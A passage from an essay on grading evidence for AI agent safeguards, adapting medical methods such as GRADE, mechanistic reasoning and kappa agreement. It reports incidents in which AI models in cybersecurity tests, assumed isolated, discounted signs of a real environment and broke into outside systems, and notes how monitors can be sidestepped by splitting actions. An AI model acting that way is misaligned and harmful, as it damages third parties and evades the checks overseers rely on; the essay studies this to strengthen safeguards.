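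High agreement in a survey may also hide how much experts differ on specific cases. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied this in *TASTE*, using 135 AI safety research proposals written by an AI model. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field, and each proposal was scored from 1 to 5 by four of them. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their scores with a partner and revised them. Baig and colleagues then checked how often researchers who had not spoken to each other preferred the same proposal.

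Researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion, little better than chance, and 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments that a researcher marked as strongly confident after discussion, which made up fewer than one in five comparisons.

The study's headline figure is higher, at 77%, but it applies to a final set of 92 pairs, chosen because one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. It is therefore an estimate of how often experts agree on cases that one of them finds clear. The best AI model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of these pairs, so a panel could not simply have replaced its experts with a model.

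A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers in *TASTE* had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. More time would probably have resolved some disagreements. *TASTE* attributes 17% of them to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. But it attributes another 23% to different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% to giving different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty.

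Experts might agree more about a safeguard they have used than about a proposal for future research. Their agreement also doesn't show that they are right, since nobody knows which proposals are better. Even so, a panel of ten shouldn't assume that its average opinion would stay about the same with different members.

### A procedure for agent safeguards

Schünemann and colleagues' proposal needs only small changes to work for agents:

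1. **Ask for cases and outcomes.** The form states the claim, then asks how many tasks the expert has seen with the safeguard and without it, how many ended in the harm, and whether the numbers come from logs or memory. It asks for the expert's opinion last, in a separate box.
2. **Collect answers separately.** Experts reply in writing before they talk to each other. If they revise their answers after a discussion, the panel keeps both versions.
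3. **Record interests.** These include employers, shares and products, and also published positions that an expert might want to defend.
4. **Remove duplicates.** Ten experts may all describe the same well-known incident, and colleagues may count the same tasks.
5. **Publish the spread.** Readers should see each expert's numbers, without names if necessary, as well as any total.
6. **Grade the observations.** The panel rates the cases like any other non-randomised evidence and does not grade the votes.

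Suppose a panel wants to know whether human approval reduces wrongful deletions by agents that manage databases. It finds no studies, so it sends the form to six engineers. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Engineer | Wrongful deletions with approval | Wrongful deletions without approval | Source | Interest | Does approval work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in 4,000 tasks | No cases | Logs | Sells an approval tool | Yes |
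| B | 1 in 1,000 | 4 in 1,000 | Logs | None | Yes |
| C | No cases | 9 in 3,000 | Memory | None | Yes |
| D | 4 in 2,000 | 5 in 2,000 | Logs | None | Unsure |
| E | 0 in 500 | 2 in 500 | Memory | None | Yes |
| F | No cases | No cases | None | Has written in favour of approval | Yes |

A survey of opinions would show that five of six experts (83%) believe approval works. But one of the five has never seen a relevant case, and two others have seen agents only with approval or only without it.

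Adding up all the cases would also mislead, because the total would largely compare A's customers with C's company, and their agents may do quite different work. More than half of the tasks with approval come from A, who sells the tool, and nearly half of those without it come from C. In total, agents wrongly deleted data in 7 of 7,500 tasks with approval and 20 of 6,500 without, a relative risk of 0.30 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.72). Differences in the agents' work could explain some of this apparently large effect.

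Experts B, D and E observed agents working both with and without approval. Together they report 5 wrongful deletions in 3,500 tasks with approval and 11 in 3,500 without. The relative risk is 0.45, but the confidence interval is 0.16 to 1.31, so approval might prevent most wrongful deletions or none.

Suppose all three companies introduced approval partway through the year, and the model may have changed at about the same time. The evidence starts with a rating of low, and the panel lowers it to very low for risk of bias and imprecision. The panel could then publish: "It is very uncertain whether approval reduces wrongful deletions (very low: three engineers' reports, 16 deletions in 7,000 tasks)."

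The panel investigates the spread by asking D how reviewers worked at D's company, where approval seems to have made little difference. D replies that they approved deletions in batches at the end of the day. This is a reason to test batch approval against individual approval, though one company's experience can't show that batches are the problem.

B and D also have logs, and the panel should ask for them. *GRADE notes* (El Mikati, Mustapha and colleagues) describes a similar approach in medicine, using data from a patient registry where no published evidence existed. With the logs, the panel could count deletions the engineers overlooked and compare tasks run on the same version of the model. A controlled test on a copy of a database would be better still, and might take less time than the survey.

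## Handling mechanistic reasoning

Some recommendations on agents are supported only by an argument about how the safeguard works, without studies or experts' cases. One such argument is that an agent cut off from the internet cannot harm outside systems. Much of the advice on restricting permissions relies on a similar argument, that an agent cannot delete a database it cannot reach. Both are mechanistic reasoning, which infers that a safeguard works from a chain of steps linking it to the outcome, without measuring the outcome.

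A panel can't ignore mechanistic arguments, because some are so convincing that few people would want a trial to confirm them, such as the argument that an unplugged machine can't send messages. But doctors have harmed many patients by acting on arguments that seemed just as plausible, so a panel needs a way to tell good arguments from bad ones.

### When a chain of reasoning counts as evidence

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2010), in *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning*, would accept mechanistic reasoning as evidence that a treatment works if the chain of inference is "not incomplete" and the reasoning takes account of possible complexity. They think most advocates of evidence-based medicine go too far in distrusting it, because badly run trials are unreliable too, and that is no reason to distrust good ones.

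Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, spells out the two conditions:

- Researchers have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome, and have established how those mechanisms behave when someone intervenes.
- The reasoning explicitly allows for mechanisms that interact and for steps that hold only some of the time.

An accurate description of a mechanism is not enough to meet the first condition. A textbook may correctly explain how a healthy heart keeps its rhythm without showing how a drug will affect that rhythm. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the disorder they are supposed to treat.

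The second condition matters because each step in a chain of reasoning adds doubt. If there are six steps, and each has a 95% chance of holding independently of the others, the chance that all six hold is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

Howick's example of reasoning that meets both conditions is about radiotherapy for large goitres, swellings of the thyroid gland that can obstruct the airway. Studies had found that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. Doctors could conclude from the mechanics of breathing that a smaller obstruction would help patients breathe, at least once any short-term swelling from the treatment had gone down. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that breathing improved. Howick suggests that the trial may not have been ethically justified, given how good the reasoning already was.

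However, comparative studies had covered most of that chain. Doctors relied on reasoning alone for just the last step, from a wider airway to easier breathing. Someone arguing for an agent safeguard could do the same by testing every step that is easy to test and reasoning only about the rest.

### The antiarrhythmic drugs

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, set out the reasoning, which had three main stages:

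1. The patient swallows the drug, and the body absorbs it and carries it to the heart.
2. The drug changes the heart's electrical activity, which reduces the extra beats.
3. Fewer extra beats mean a lower risk of sudden death.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether patients lived longer on the drugs. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators recruited 2,309 heart attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and at most mild symptoms. They first tried the drugs on these patients, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed to receive either a drug or a placebo. The table shows the results for two of the three drugs after an average of ten months.

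| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest that the patient survived | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

That is about one extra death for every 22 patients who took the drugs, and the investigators stopped this part of the trial.

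Every patient in the comparison had already had fewer extra heartbeats after taking one of the drugs, so the first two stages of the reasoning were correct. The mistake was in stage 3, because the drugs also set off some other process that killed patients. Two years later, the investigators still didn't know what that process was. More studies of the first two stages would only have made doctors more confident in a harmful treatment.

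An agent safeguard can have the same gap between what it does and what people want from it. In one setting, the verifier that Sah and colleagues tested blocked most forbidden proposals but hardly reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by breaking a rule.

### How much weight to give it

Methodologists disagree about what a panel should do with mechanistic reasoning, and the main positions would lead to quite different grades for agent safeguards.

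In the Oxford 2011 levels, Howick and colleagues put mechanism-based reasoning at level 5, the lowest, for questions about diagnosis, screening, and the benefits and harms of treatment. The argument about goitres is therefore at the same level as the theory of bodily humours that doctors once used to justify bloodletting, and the table has no provision for raising the level when the reasoning is good.

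An article on the website of the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine argues that ranking mechanisms at all is a category error. On this view, researchers can grade the studies that show how a mechanism works, but the mechanism itself only helps people form hypotheses and interpret results. The distinction is useful, but a panel with only a mechanism to go on must still decide how confident to be. The article helps somewhat, since it accepts that a strong mechanism makes a hypothesis more probable before anyone tests it.

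GRADE has no level for mechanistic reasoning. Panels use such reasoning mainly to judge indirectness, by asking whether a treatment would work differently outside the trials. Guyatt and colleagues call mechanistic reasoning "less secure" than direct evidence, although it can be decisive, as when laboratory findings led a panel to reverse its advice on antibody drugs for covid-19. When researchers study a mechanism directly, GRADE treats their results as a surrogate for the outcome, according to *An abductive inferential system approach to weight of evidence syntheses*.

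GRADE's weak point is that nobody has to rate the mechanistic reasoning itself. Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, complain that tools such as GRADE do not assess the assumptions about mechanisms that researchers used to design their studies. A panel might carefully rate ten simulated tests of an agent safeguard, then apply the results to real offices based on an argument it never examined.

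Howick wants a somewhat larger role for high-quality mechanistic reasoning, which in rare cases could establish that a treatment works without a trial of the final outcome. But it is hard to know whether a chain has nothing missing. Wilde (2021) discusses the problem of masking, in which another mechanism counteracts the one researchers have established. The drug dalcetrapib improved patients' balance of "good" to "bad" cholesterol, but a trial found no significant effect on their risk of heart disease. Later research identified one genetic group that seemed to benefit and another that the drug harmed. Howick's first condition would exclude this case, but only in hindsight. Many doctors who prescribed antiarrhythmic drugs probably thought they knew the whole chain.

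A group of philosophers including Clarke, Gillies, Illari, Russo, Williamson and Parkkinen proposes a programme called EBM+. They argue that researchers who want to establish that a treatment causes an outcome need evidence that the two are correlated and that some mechanism could explain the correlation. They therefore want reviewers to appraise studies of mechanisms alongside trials. *The evidence that evidence-based medicine omits* (2013) argues that mechanism studies can matter more than trials, because a correlation may always have another explanation.

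EBM+ counts a wide range of research as mechanism studies, including laboratory experiments, simulations and trials that measure an intermediate step. Its supporters distinguish this research from a merely persuasive story. Parkkinen and colleagues reply that doctors in the antiarrhythmic case had little reason to think that suppressing extra beats was a good surrogate for preventing deaths, and that a proper look at the evidence might have stopped them from prescribing the drugs. They admit that this is easier to see in retrospect, and that mechanism studies alone are not normally enough to justify a treatment.

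Howick objects that medicine often uses treatments without a known mechanism. Doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand how general anaesthesia works. Parkkinen and colleagues accept that trials alone can be enough if several large, sound ones consistently find a big effect, but they think this is rare.

A more serious worry is that EBM+ could help companies promote poor products, because reviewers would have more judgments to make and companies would have more studies to choose from. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) sets out this criticism to answer it. One of its examples is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that received accelerated approval from the US regulator largely on mechanistic evidence. Critics considered that evidence weak, and the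 drug's maker later abandoned it. Expert bodies can also weigh the same sort of evidence very differently, as they did in the dispute over whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer.

Jones and colleagues reply that requiring both kinds of evidence makes approval harder, and that mechanism studies and trials tend to have different biases, so each can expose errors in the other. This argument is convincing when mechanism studies are required in addition to trials, but less so when there are no trials and the company selling the safeguard also supplies the account of how it works.

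Howick's position seems the most useful for agents, because parts of the chain are much easier to inspect than a human body. Engineers wrote the software that passes an agent's commands to other systems, so they can read the code to see what it permits. But nobody can tell from the code what the model will decide to do, or whether a tired employee will approve it. Those steps are more like biology than the mechanics of breathing, so reasoning about them needs the same caution as reasoning about biology.

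### Isolating an agent, step by step

Suppose a company tests agents' hacking skills on a machine that is meant to have no outside connection. It claims that this prevents unauthorised changes to outside systems. The chain might look like this:

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent can act only by running commands on the test machine | Enforced by design | The software gives the model no other tools |
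| 2. The machine has no working connection to outside systems | Assumed | Engineers planned it that way, but nobody checks before each test |
| 3. The agent cannot use a flaw in the isolation software to get out | Tested | Security staff tried to break out and failed |
| 4. Without a way out, no command can reach an outside system | Enforced by design | The data have no route to travel |
| 5. Nobody moves the agent's code to a connected machine and runs it | Assumed | Staff have instructions not to |

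A step enforced by design holds no matter what the agent decides to do. A step supported by testing is less secure, because failed attempts to break out don't rule out a rare success, and a more capable agent might find a flaw that staff missed.

The chain of reasoning covers only harm to outside systems. The agent could still destroy everything on the test machine, and the argument doesn't show how much less useful a test becomes without internet access.

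Step 2 failed in four incidents that Anthropic reported between 30 July and 9 September 2026, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

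The reasoning about isolation was sound, since a machine without a connection can't reach outside systems. But it was applied to tests that were wrongly assumed to have no connection, which someone could have checked.

The same mistake weakened a second safeguard. A model might hold back from attacking a real company, but the testers had told these models that nothing around them was real. Suppose, for illustration, that isolation fails in one test in 100 and that a model would attack a target it knows is real in one test in 100. If the two failures are independent, both happen in one test in 10,000. But if the model always attacks because it believes the target is simulated, harm occurs whenever isolation fails, which is one test in 100.

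Trusting a test's isolation can therefore create a risk. When isolation fails, the test is as exposed as an ordinary online test, and it may be more dangerous if the testers have skipped precautions they would otherwise have taken.

A panel should therefore grade two claims separately:

- **If a machine has no outside connection and the agent cannot leave it, the agent's commands cannot change outside systems.** This deserves high certainty without a trial.
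- **Companies that run tests in isolation prevent harm to outside systems.** This depends on how often the set-up is wrong and how staff behave. The four incidents show that the practice can fail, but calculating how often would also require the number of tests. A panel could be fairly confident that isolation reduces harm compared with online testing, and much less confident that it eliminates it.

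The company in the example could strengthen step 2 with little effort. Before each test, a program on the machine could try to contact several outside addresses, and the test would start only if every attempt failed. This check would test step 2, but only for the routes the program tries.

Other companies that copy the design need to know which steps will hold for them. Howick and colleagues describe a similar problem with a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, where severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Children's bodies presumably used the food the same way in both places, but families in Bangladesh often gave it to other relatives. The project also taught mothers about nutrition, but men did the shopping and mothers-in-law ran many of the households.

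The philosopher Daniel Steel suggests comparing only the stages of a mechanism that are most likely to differ between two settings. For isolation, step 4 is the same everywhere, so a company that copies the design should concentrate on its own network settings and on what its staff do with the agent's files.

### What a formal proof settles

Some developers go beyond argument and offer a mathematical proof about an agent's behaviour. Dantas and colleagues define what such a proof has to show. An agent's plan is a finite sequence of actions:

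π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

A safety rule, φ, is a formula in temporal logic, such as one meaning "no deletion happens until a backup has finished". Verifying the plan, π, means showing that it satisfies the rule, written π ⊨ φ. A developer might also prove more generally that a checker lets through only sequences that satisfy φ.

A general proof covers every possible sequence, including ones that no tester would think of, so a correct proof can rule out a rare failure, which no number of test runs can do. But the proof applies to a formal description of the system, and three questions about the real system remain open.

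**Does the rule express what people meant?** An agent could back up an empty folder, delete the customer database and still satisfy the rule above. The review by Dantas and colleagues found that language models that translate instructions into formal rules often get the grammar right but the meaning wrong. Proving that an agent obeys a mistranslated rule gives false assurance.

**Does the description match the running system?** The checker may recognise the command "delete" but not a command that overwrites every record with blanks. Another program may also access the database without going through the checker.

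**Does the rule cover the whole task?** Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents. It reduced unsafe actions by 65.37% in one study of household agents, but they note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. An agent limited to $1,000 per payment could still send the same fraudster ten payments of $900.

Every approach in the review has at least one of five flaws: it is mathematically unsound, it is incomplete, it is impractical for large systems, it is unfaithful to the intended meaning, or it makes the agent less useful.

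A proof also changes what further evidence a panel should look for. Dantas and colleagues gave a very low rating to the claim that enforcing temporal-logic rules produces 100% compliance. If someone has proved that the checker blocks every violation, the panel should already expect 100% compliance, and more runs of the same test would add little. The panel would learn more from a study of whether agents that comply do less harm.

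A panel can use a proof to mark one step of a chain as enforced by design. Terminal 3's claim that its payroll agent cannot leak salaries "by design" also covers only one step, whether or not it is proved. An agent can't leak data it never receives, but somebody still has to check that salaries don't reach it another way, such as in an email an employee asks it to summarise.

### A checklist for grading a mechanistic argument

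1. **Write out the chain.** Start with the safeguard and end with the harm, with one claim per step. Include the steps that depend on people.
2. **Mark each step as enforced by design, tested or assumed.** For a tested step, cite the test and record whether it used the real set-up or a copy.
3. **Look for opposing effects.** Ask whether the safeguard could make staff less careful, or lead the agent to reach the same result another way. Search for reports of similar safeguards that failed.
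4. **Look for shared causes of failure.** If one wrong setting could defeat two steps, do not count them as independent protection.
5. **Test the assumptions that are cheap to test.** An hour's work may remove the main doubt.
6. **Rate the whole claim no higher than its weakest step.** Rate it lower still if several steps are doubtful. An assumed step that could easily fail usually means low or very low certainty, however solid the rest of the chain is.
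7. **Print the weakest step beside the rating.** For example: "Low: nobody checks the network connection before each test."

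## Checking whether graders agree

Two people can use the same checklist and studies and still rate a safeguard differently. If this happens often, a rating depends as much on the grader as on the evidence. A panel can check for this by having two people grade the same claims separately. The usual measure of their agreement is kappa, which is easy to misread when most of the evidence is weak, as it is for agents.

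### How kappa works

Suppose two graders each rate 20 claims about agent safeguards, with these invented results:

| | Grader B: very low | Grader B: moderate |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: very low** | 17 | 1 |
| **Grader A: moderate** | 1 | 1 |

They agree on 18 of the 20 claims, or 90%. But each of them rated 18 claims very low, so they would often have agreed even if they had handed out those ratings at random. Both would have said "very low" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims and "moderate" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Kappa shows how much of the remaining 18% they achieved:

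κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, agreement is slight for values up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that.

The same 90% agreement can give very different kappas:

| Both very low | Both moderate | Split | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | AC1 |
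|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 2, one each way | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 17 | 1 | 2, one each way | 90% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 18 | 0 | 2, both the same way | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.90 |

Kappa decreases down the table because a growing share of the agreement is on very low ratings, which reveal little about whether the graders can recognise better evidence. Three of the 20 claims above received a moderate rating from at least one grader, and the graders agreed on only one of them. That disagreement matters to a reader who wants to know which safeguards have decent support.

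In the last row, one grader rated everything very low, which makes kappa zero however often the other grader agrees. If both graders rate everything very low, kappa is undefined because the expected agreement is 100%. A grader could easily rate all the evidence on agents very low. Dantas and colleagues rated seven of their nine claims very low and two moderate, so a second grader who rated all nine very low would agree with them 78% of the time and have a kappa of zero.

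The last column shows AC1, an alternative to kappa that the statistician Kilem Gwet designed for lopsided ratings. It calculates chance agreement as Σ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) / (k − 1), where πᵢ is the average share of ratings at level i and k is the number of levels, here GRADE's four. When most ratings fall at one level, chance agreement is small, so AC1 stays close to the raw agreement. This avoids kappa's odd results but can hide disagreement about the few claims with better evidence.

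Specific agreement is easier to interpret. The two graders gave four moderate ratings in total, and for two of these (50%) the other grader gave the same rating. The same was true for 34 of their 36 very low ratings (94%).

Twenty claims are also too few for a reliable kappa. The 95% interval around 0.44 runs from about −0.2 to the maximum of 1. If both graders had said "very low" on one of the two claims they disagreed on, kappa would have been 0.64, and the agreement would have been labeled substantial instead of moderate.

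### How often medical graders agree

The largest set of double-graded evidence comes from *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015). Researchers graded 160 bodies of evidence using a version of GRADE from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Agreement was 0.56 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.68). The grades were spread over all four levels, with 17 high, 68 moderate, 51 low and 24 insufficient (AHRQ's lowest level), so clustering at one level doesn't explain why agreement was only moderate.

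Two smaller studies looked at where graders disagree. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, applied GRADE to three of their own centre's reviews, on bronchiolitis in children, torn shoulder tendons and pain after hip fracture. Two people graded each review separately, producing 111 pairs of assessments. All the graders had years of experience with systematic reviews and had read the guidance, but none had formal training in GRADE.

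In *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach*, Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2012) gave 22 experienced reviewers the same ten exercises on drugs for depression and rheumatoid arthritis. Every reviewer received the same summary tables, so differences in searching for studies could not cause disagreement.

The table shows kappa values from Hartling and colleagues and AC1 values from Berkman and colleagues. The percentages are raw agreement, which Hartling and colleagues reported when a grader gave the same answer throughout.

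| | Hartling: bronchiolitis | Hartling: shoulder | Hartling: hip | Berkman: trials | Berkman: observational studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Inconsistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Indirectness | 41% | 100% | 100% | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Imprecision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 | 0.22 | – |

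Imprecision was a problem in every column. Graders struggled most when nobody had combined the studies into one estimate, because they had no single confidence interval to compare with a threshold, and often no threshold either. Hartling and colleagues found it critical to set a threshold for each outcome in advance, which reviewers don't normally do. Graders in both studies were also unsure how to rate evidence that two treatments work equally well.

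Other researchers have found imprecision fairly easy to grade consistently. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which graders were most consistent on imprecision and risk of bias, and least consistent on indirectness. The results may differ because the graders had different kinds of evidence. Only one of Berkman and colleagues' ten exercises supplied a pooled estimate with its interval, and 82% of reviewers gave that one the same precision score. Few claims about agent safeguards have a pooled estimate, so graders should expect imprecision to be harder to judge.

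Risk of bias was hardest to grade for non-randomised studies. Hartling and colleagues had to convert scores from 0 to 9 on a checklist for cohort studies into "low", "medium" or "high" risk, without a rule for doing so. They also disagreed about whether every non-randomised study should start at high risk or a careful one could start at medium.

Whether evidence about pain counted as indirect depended on the review's question. Pain was a main outcome in the hip review, but only a surrogate for function in the shoulder review. Hartling and colleagues suggest deciding before grading which outcomes are surrogates, which would remove this source of disagreement.

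Even graders who agreed on all of this could give different final grades. In one of Berkman and colleagues' exercises, on nausea from two antidepressants, five pairs of reviewers all described the trials as consistent, direct and imprecise, with a medium risk of bias. Three pairs graded the evidence moderate, one low and one insufficient. AHRQ let each centre choose how to combine its judgments into a grade. GRADE's usual method of lowering the grade one level for each serious problem would have left the reviewers less room to differ, though Hartling and colleagues found that graders applied that inconsistently too. Some of those graders thought any evidence should be graded at least "low", and saved "very low" for claims with none.

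### What training and pairing changed

Training in GRADE seems to help a lot. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group to rate 16 outcomes after two practice exercises. The raters first recorded an overall impression, then applied GRADE step by step. Reliability rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. Despite their expertise, the members' first impressions were no more consistent than the students'.

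Part of the gain may have come from looking at the evidence twice, since everyone gave a first impression before applying GRADE. The figures also describe two raters together, and they rise to between 0.74 and 0.84 for three or four raters, as expected if the measure describes the average of several people's ratings. In that case, a single grader's reliability would be between 0.5 and 0.6, much closer to the result from Gartlehner and colleagues.

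Discussion in pairs helped less. In Berkman and colleagues' study, each reviewer worked alone and then settled differences with a colleague from the same institution. Agreement across pairs on the precision of trials rose from 0.23 to 0.47, but agreement on the overall grade rose only from 0.20 to 0.24. Mustafa and colleagues found no improvement from consensus ratings. Two reviewers who discuss their ratings will usually reach a shared answer, but it may differ from another pair's.

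Berkman and colleagues found that reviewers who had done more systematic reviews tended to agree with each other more on the separate judgments but less on the final grade. Perhaps the experienced reviewers felt freer to combine the judgments in their own way.

Detailed rules produce higher agreement, at least between graders who share them. Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, built a checklist whose answers feed into a statistical model that calculates the GRADE level. Two researchers used it separately on 28 meta-analyses of randomised trials and reached a weighted kappa of 0.79. Weighting gives partial credit for near misses. With four levels, ratings one level apart earned 0.89 of a full match, so the figure isn't directly comparable with an ordinary kappa.

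When Llewellyn and colleagues compared the tool with an experienced GRADE user on 15 reviews, the weighted kappa was only 0.11. After they adjusted the tool, it rose to 0.35, with a very wide interval. One cause of the disagreement was that the tool added up many small flaws, while the GRADE user ignored any flaw too small to lower the rating by a level. Two people using the same strict checklist may therefore agree with each other and still be far from an expert's rating.

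An average can also hide low agreement between one pair of graders. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a review of reviews, one researcher graded evidence alongside each of three colleagues. The average kappa was 0.75, but the kappas for the three pairs were 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

### Different rules for the same flaws

Graders can agree about every flaw in a study and still rate it differently because they have different cut-offs. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews that set different limits for calling a study's overall risk of bias high:

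| Review | Flaws needed for "high risk" |
|---|---|
| Drugs to prevent stomach bleeding in intensive care | 1 |
| Red and processed meat, and heart and metabolic disease | 2 of 7 |
| An antipsychotic drug and broken bones | 3 of 8 |

A study with two serious flaws would be at high risk under the first two reviews' rules but at low risk under the third's. Guyatt and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever establish how many flaws should make a study high risk, because nobody knows how often a given flaw distorts a result.

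The same could happen when a test of an agent safeguard has two flaws, such as an unblinded AI scorer and discarded runs. A grader who allows only one flaw would call the test high risk, and a grader who allows two would not. Discussing the test further wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about what happened in it.

### Two disputes between organisations

Organisations also disagree publicly about evidence. Two well-known disputes, over red meat and the weedkiller glyphosate, show how hard it can be to tell what a disagreement is about.

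In 2019 the nutrition guideline panel NutriRECS suggested in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that adults continue to eat red and processed meat at their current levels. This was a weak recommendation based on low-certainty evidence. Eleven of the 14 panel members voted for it, and the other three preferred a weak recommendation to eat less.

NutriRECS used GRADE. Most of the evidence came from cohort studies, which start at low certainty, and the links between meat and disease were too weak to raise the rating. The panel judged the possible benefit of cutting out three servings of meat a week to be small. It also concluded from research on people's preferences that many meat eaters would not want to change their diet for such a small and uncertain gain. It left out effects on the environment and animals.

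Prominent nutrition researchers, including several at Harvard, objected strongly, and some asked the journal to hold the guideline back. They argued that GRADE was designed for drug trials and doesn't suit their field. Nobody can randomly assign thousands of people to eat or avoid meat for decades, so a scheme that starts cohort studies at a low rating will rate most evidence about diet and disease as weak. They preferred schemes such as NutriGrade, which can rate consistent cohort studies higher. They also pointed out that a benefit too small for one person to care about could prevent many deaths across a population.

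Evidence doesn't become more certain because a trial is impossible. People who eat little meat may also smoke less and exercise more, and this problem is just as serious when no trial can be done. The critics are right that waiting for perfect trials would mean never giving advice on diet, but that is a better argument for acting on low-certainty evidence than for rating it higher.

The glyphosate dispute began in 2015. In March the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans.

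IARC's experts found limited evidence linking glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma in people, sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in laboratory animals, and strong evidence that it can damage DNA and cause oxidative stress, another form of cell damage. EFSA considered the evidence in people very limited and did not accept that the animal studies showed a risk of cancer.

The two bodies had not read all the same evidence. IARC uses only publicly available studies, so that outsiders can check its reasoning. EFSA also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted. These gave it more data, but critics objected that other scientists could not fully examine them.

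They also interpreted the shared animal studies differently. IARC's experts gave weight to trend tests, which check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. EFSA relied more on comparing each dose group with the untreated animals, and discounted some tumours that appeared only at very high doses or at rates seen in untreated animals in earlier studies. A gradual rise can produce a significant trend even when no single dose group differs clearly from the untreated animals.

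Finally, IARC considered studies of commercial weedkillers as well as glyphosate itself, while EFSA's conclusion was about glyphosate alone. Commercial products contain other chemicals, so both conclusions could in principle be correct.

IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators assess the risk at realistic doses. People often use this difference to explain the dispute over glyphosate, but it cannot explain all of it, because EFSA's statement was also about whether glyphosate is a hazard.

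| What the sides differed on | Red meat | Glyphosate |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Little, since both sides drew on much the same cohort studies | EFSA used unpublished studies that IARC excluded |
| Rules | Whether cohort studies should start at low certainty | How to decide whether animal studies show more tumours |
| Question | Advice for one person, or benefit to a population | Glyphosate alone, or also the products that contain it |

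Each kind of disagreement needs a different response. If two panels have read different tests of an agent safeguard, they can share the tests with each other. If they give the same test different starting ratings, they can publish the result under both rules so readers can see how much the choice matters. If one panel is asking whether a checker stops attacks and the other is asking whether a small company should pay for it, they need to rate these as two separate claims.

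### When graders see different evidence

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) provides an early measurement of how this works for agents. Its scheme gives a released version of an agent a level from 0 to 7 stripes. It covers 40 capabilities, such as limiting how long a run can last and asking a person before consequential actions. Each capability gets a rating from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and a separate label records the kind of evidence behind the rating, from documentation (E1) and code (E2) up to independent testing (E5b).

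A safeguard that looks strong but appears only in the documentation is therefore a 3 at E1. The evidence label describes how sure one can be that the agent has the safeguard, not whether the safeguard reduces harm. AgentStripes then combines the strength rating and the evidence label into one score. A strong safeguard at E1 earns 0.50 of the available credit and an adequate one at E2 earns 0.47, so readers need the separate ratings, which Naik and colleagues also publish, to tell them apart.

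Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agent projects. For each one, a program selected up to 90,000 characters of code and documentation, and three AI models rated it from that selection. They then measured how well the results held up:

| Comparison | Same level | Kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| New judges, same selection of files | 27 of 30 | 0.79 (0.52 to 1.00) |
| New judges, and for most projects a different selection | 11 of 22 | 0.09 (−0.24 to 0.42) |

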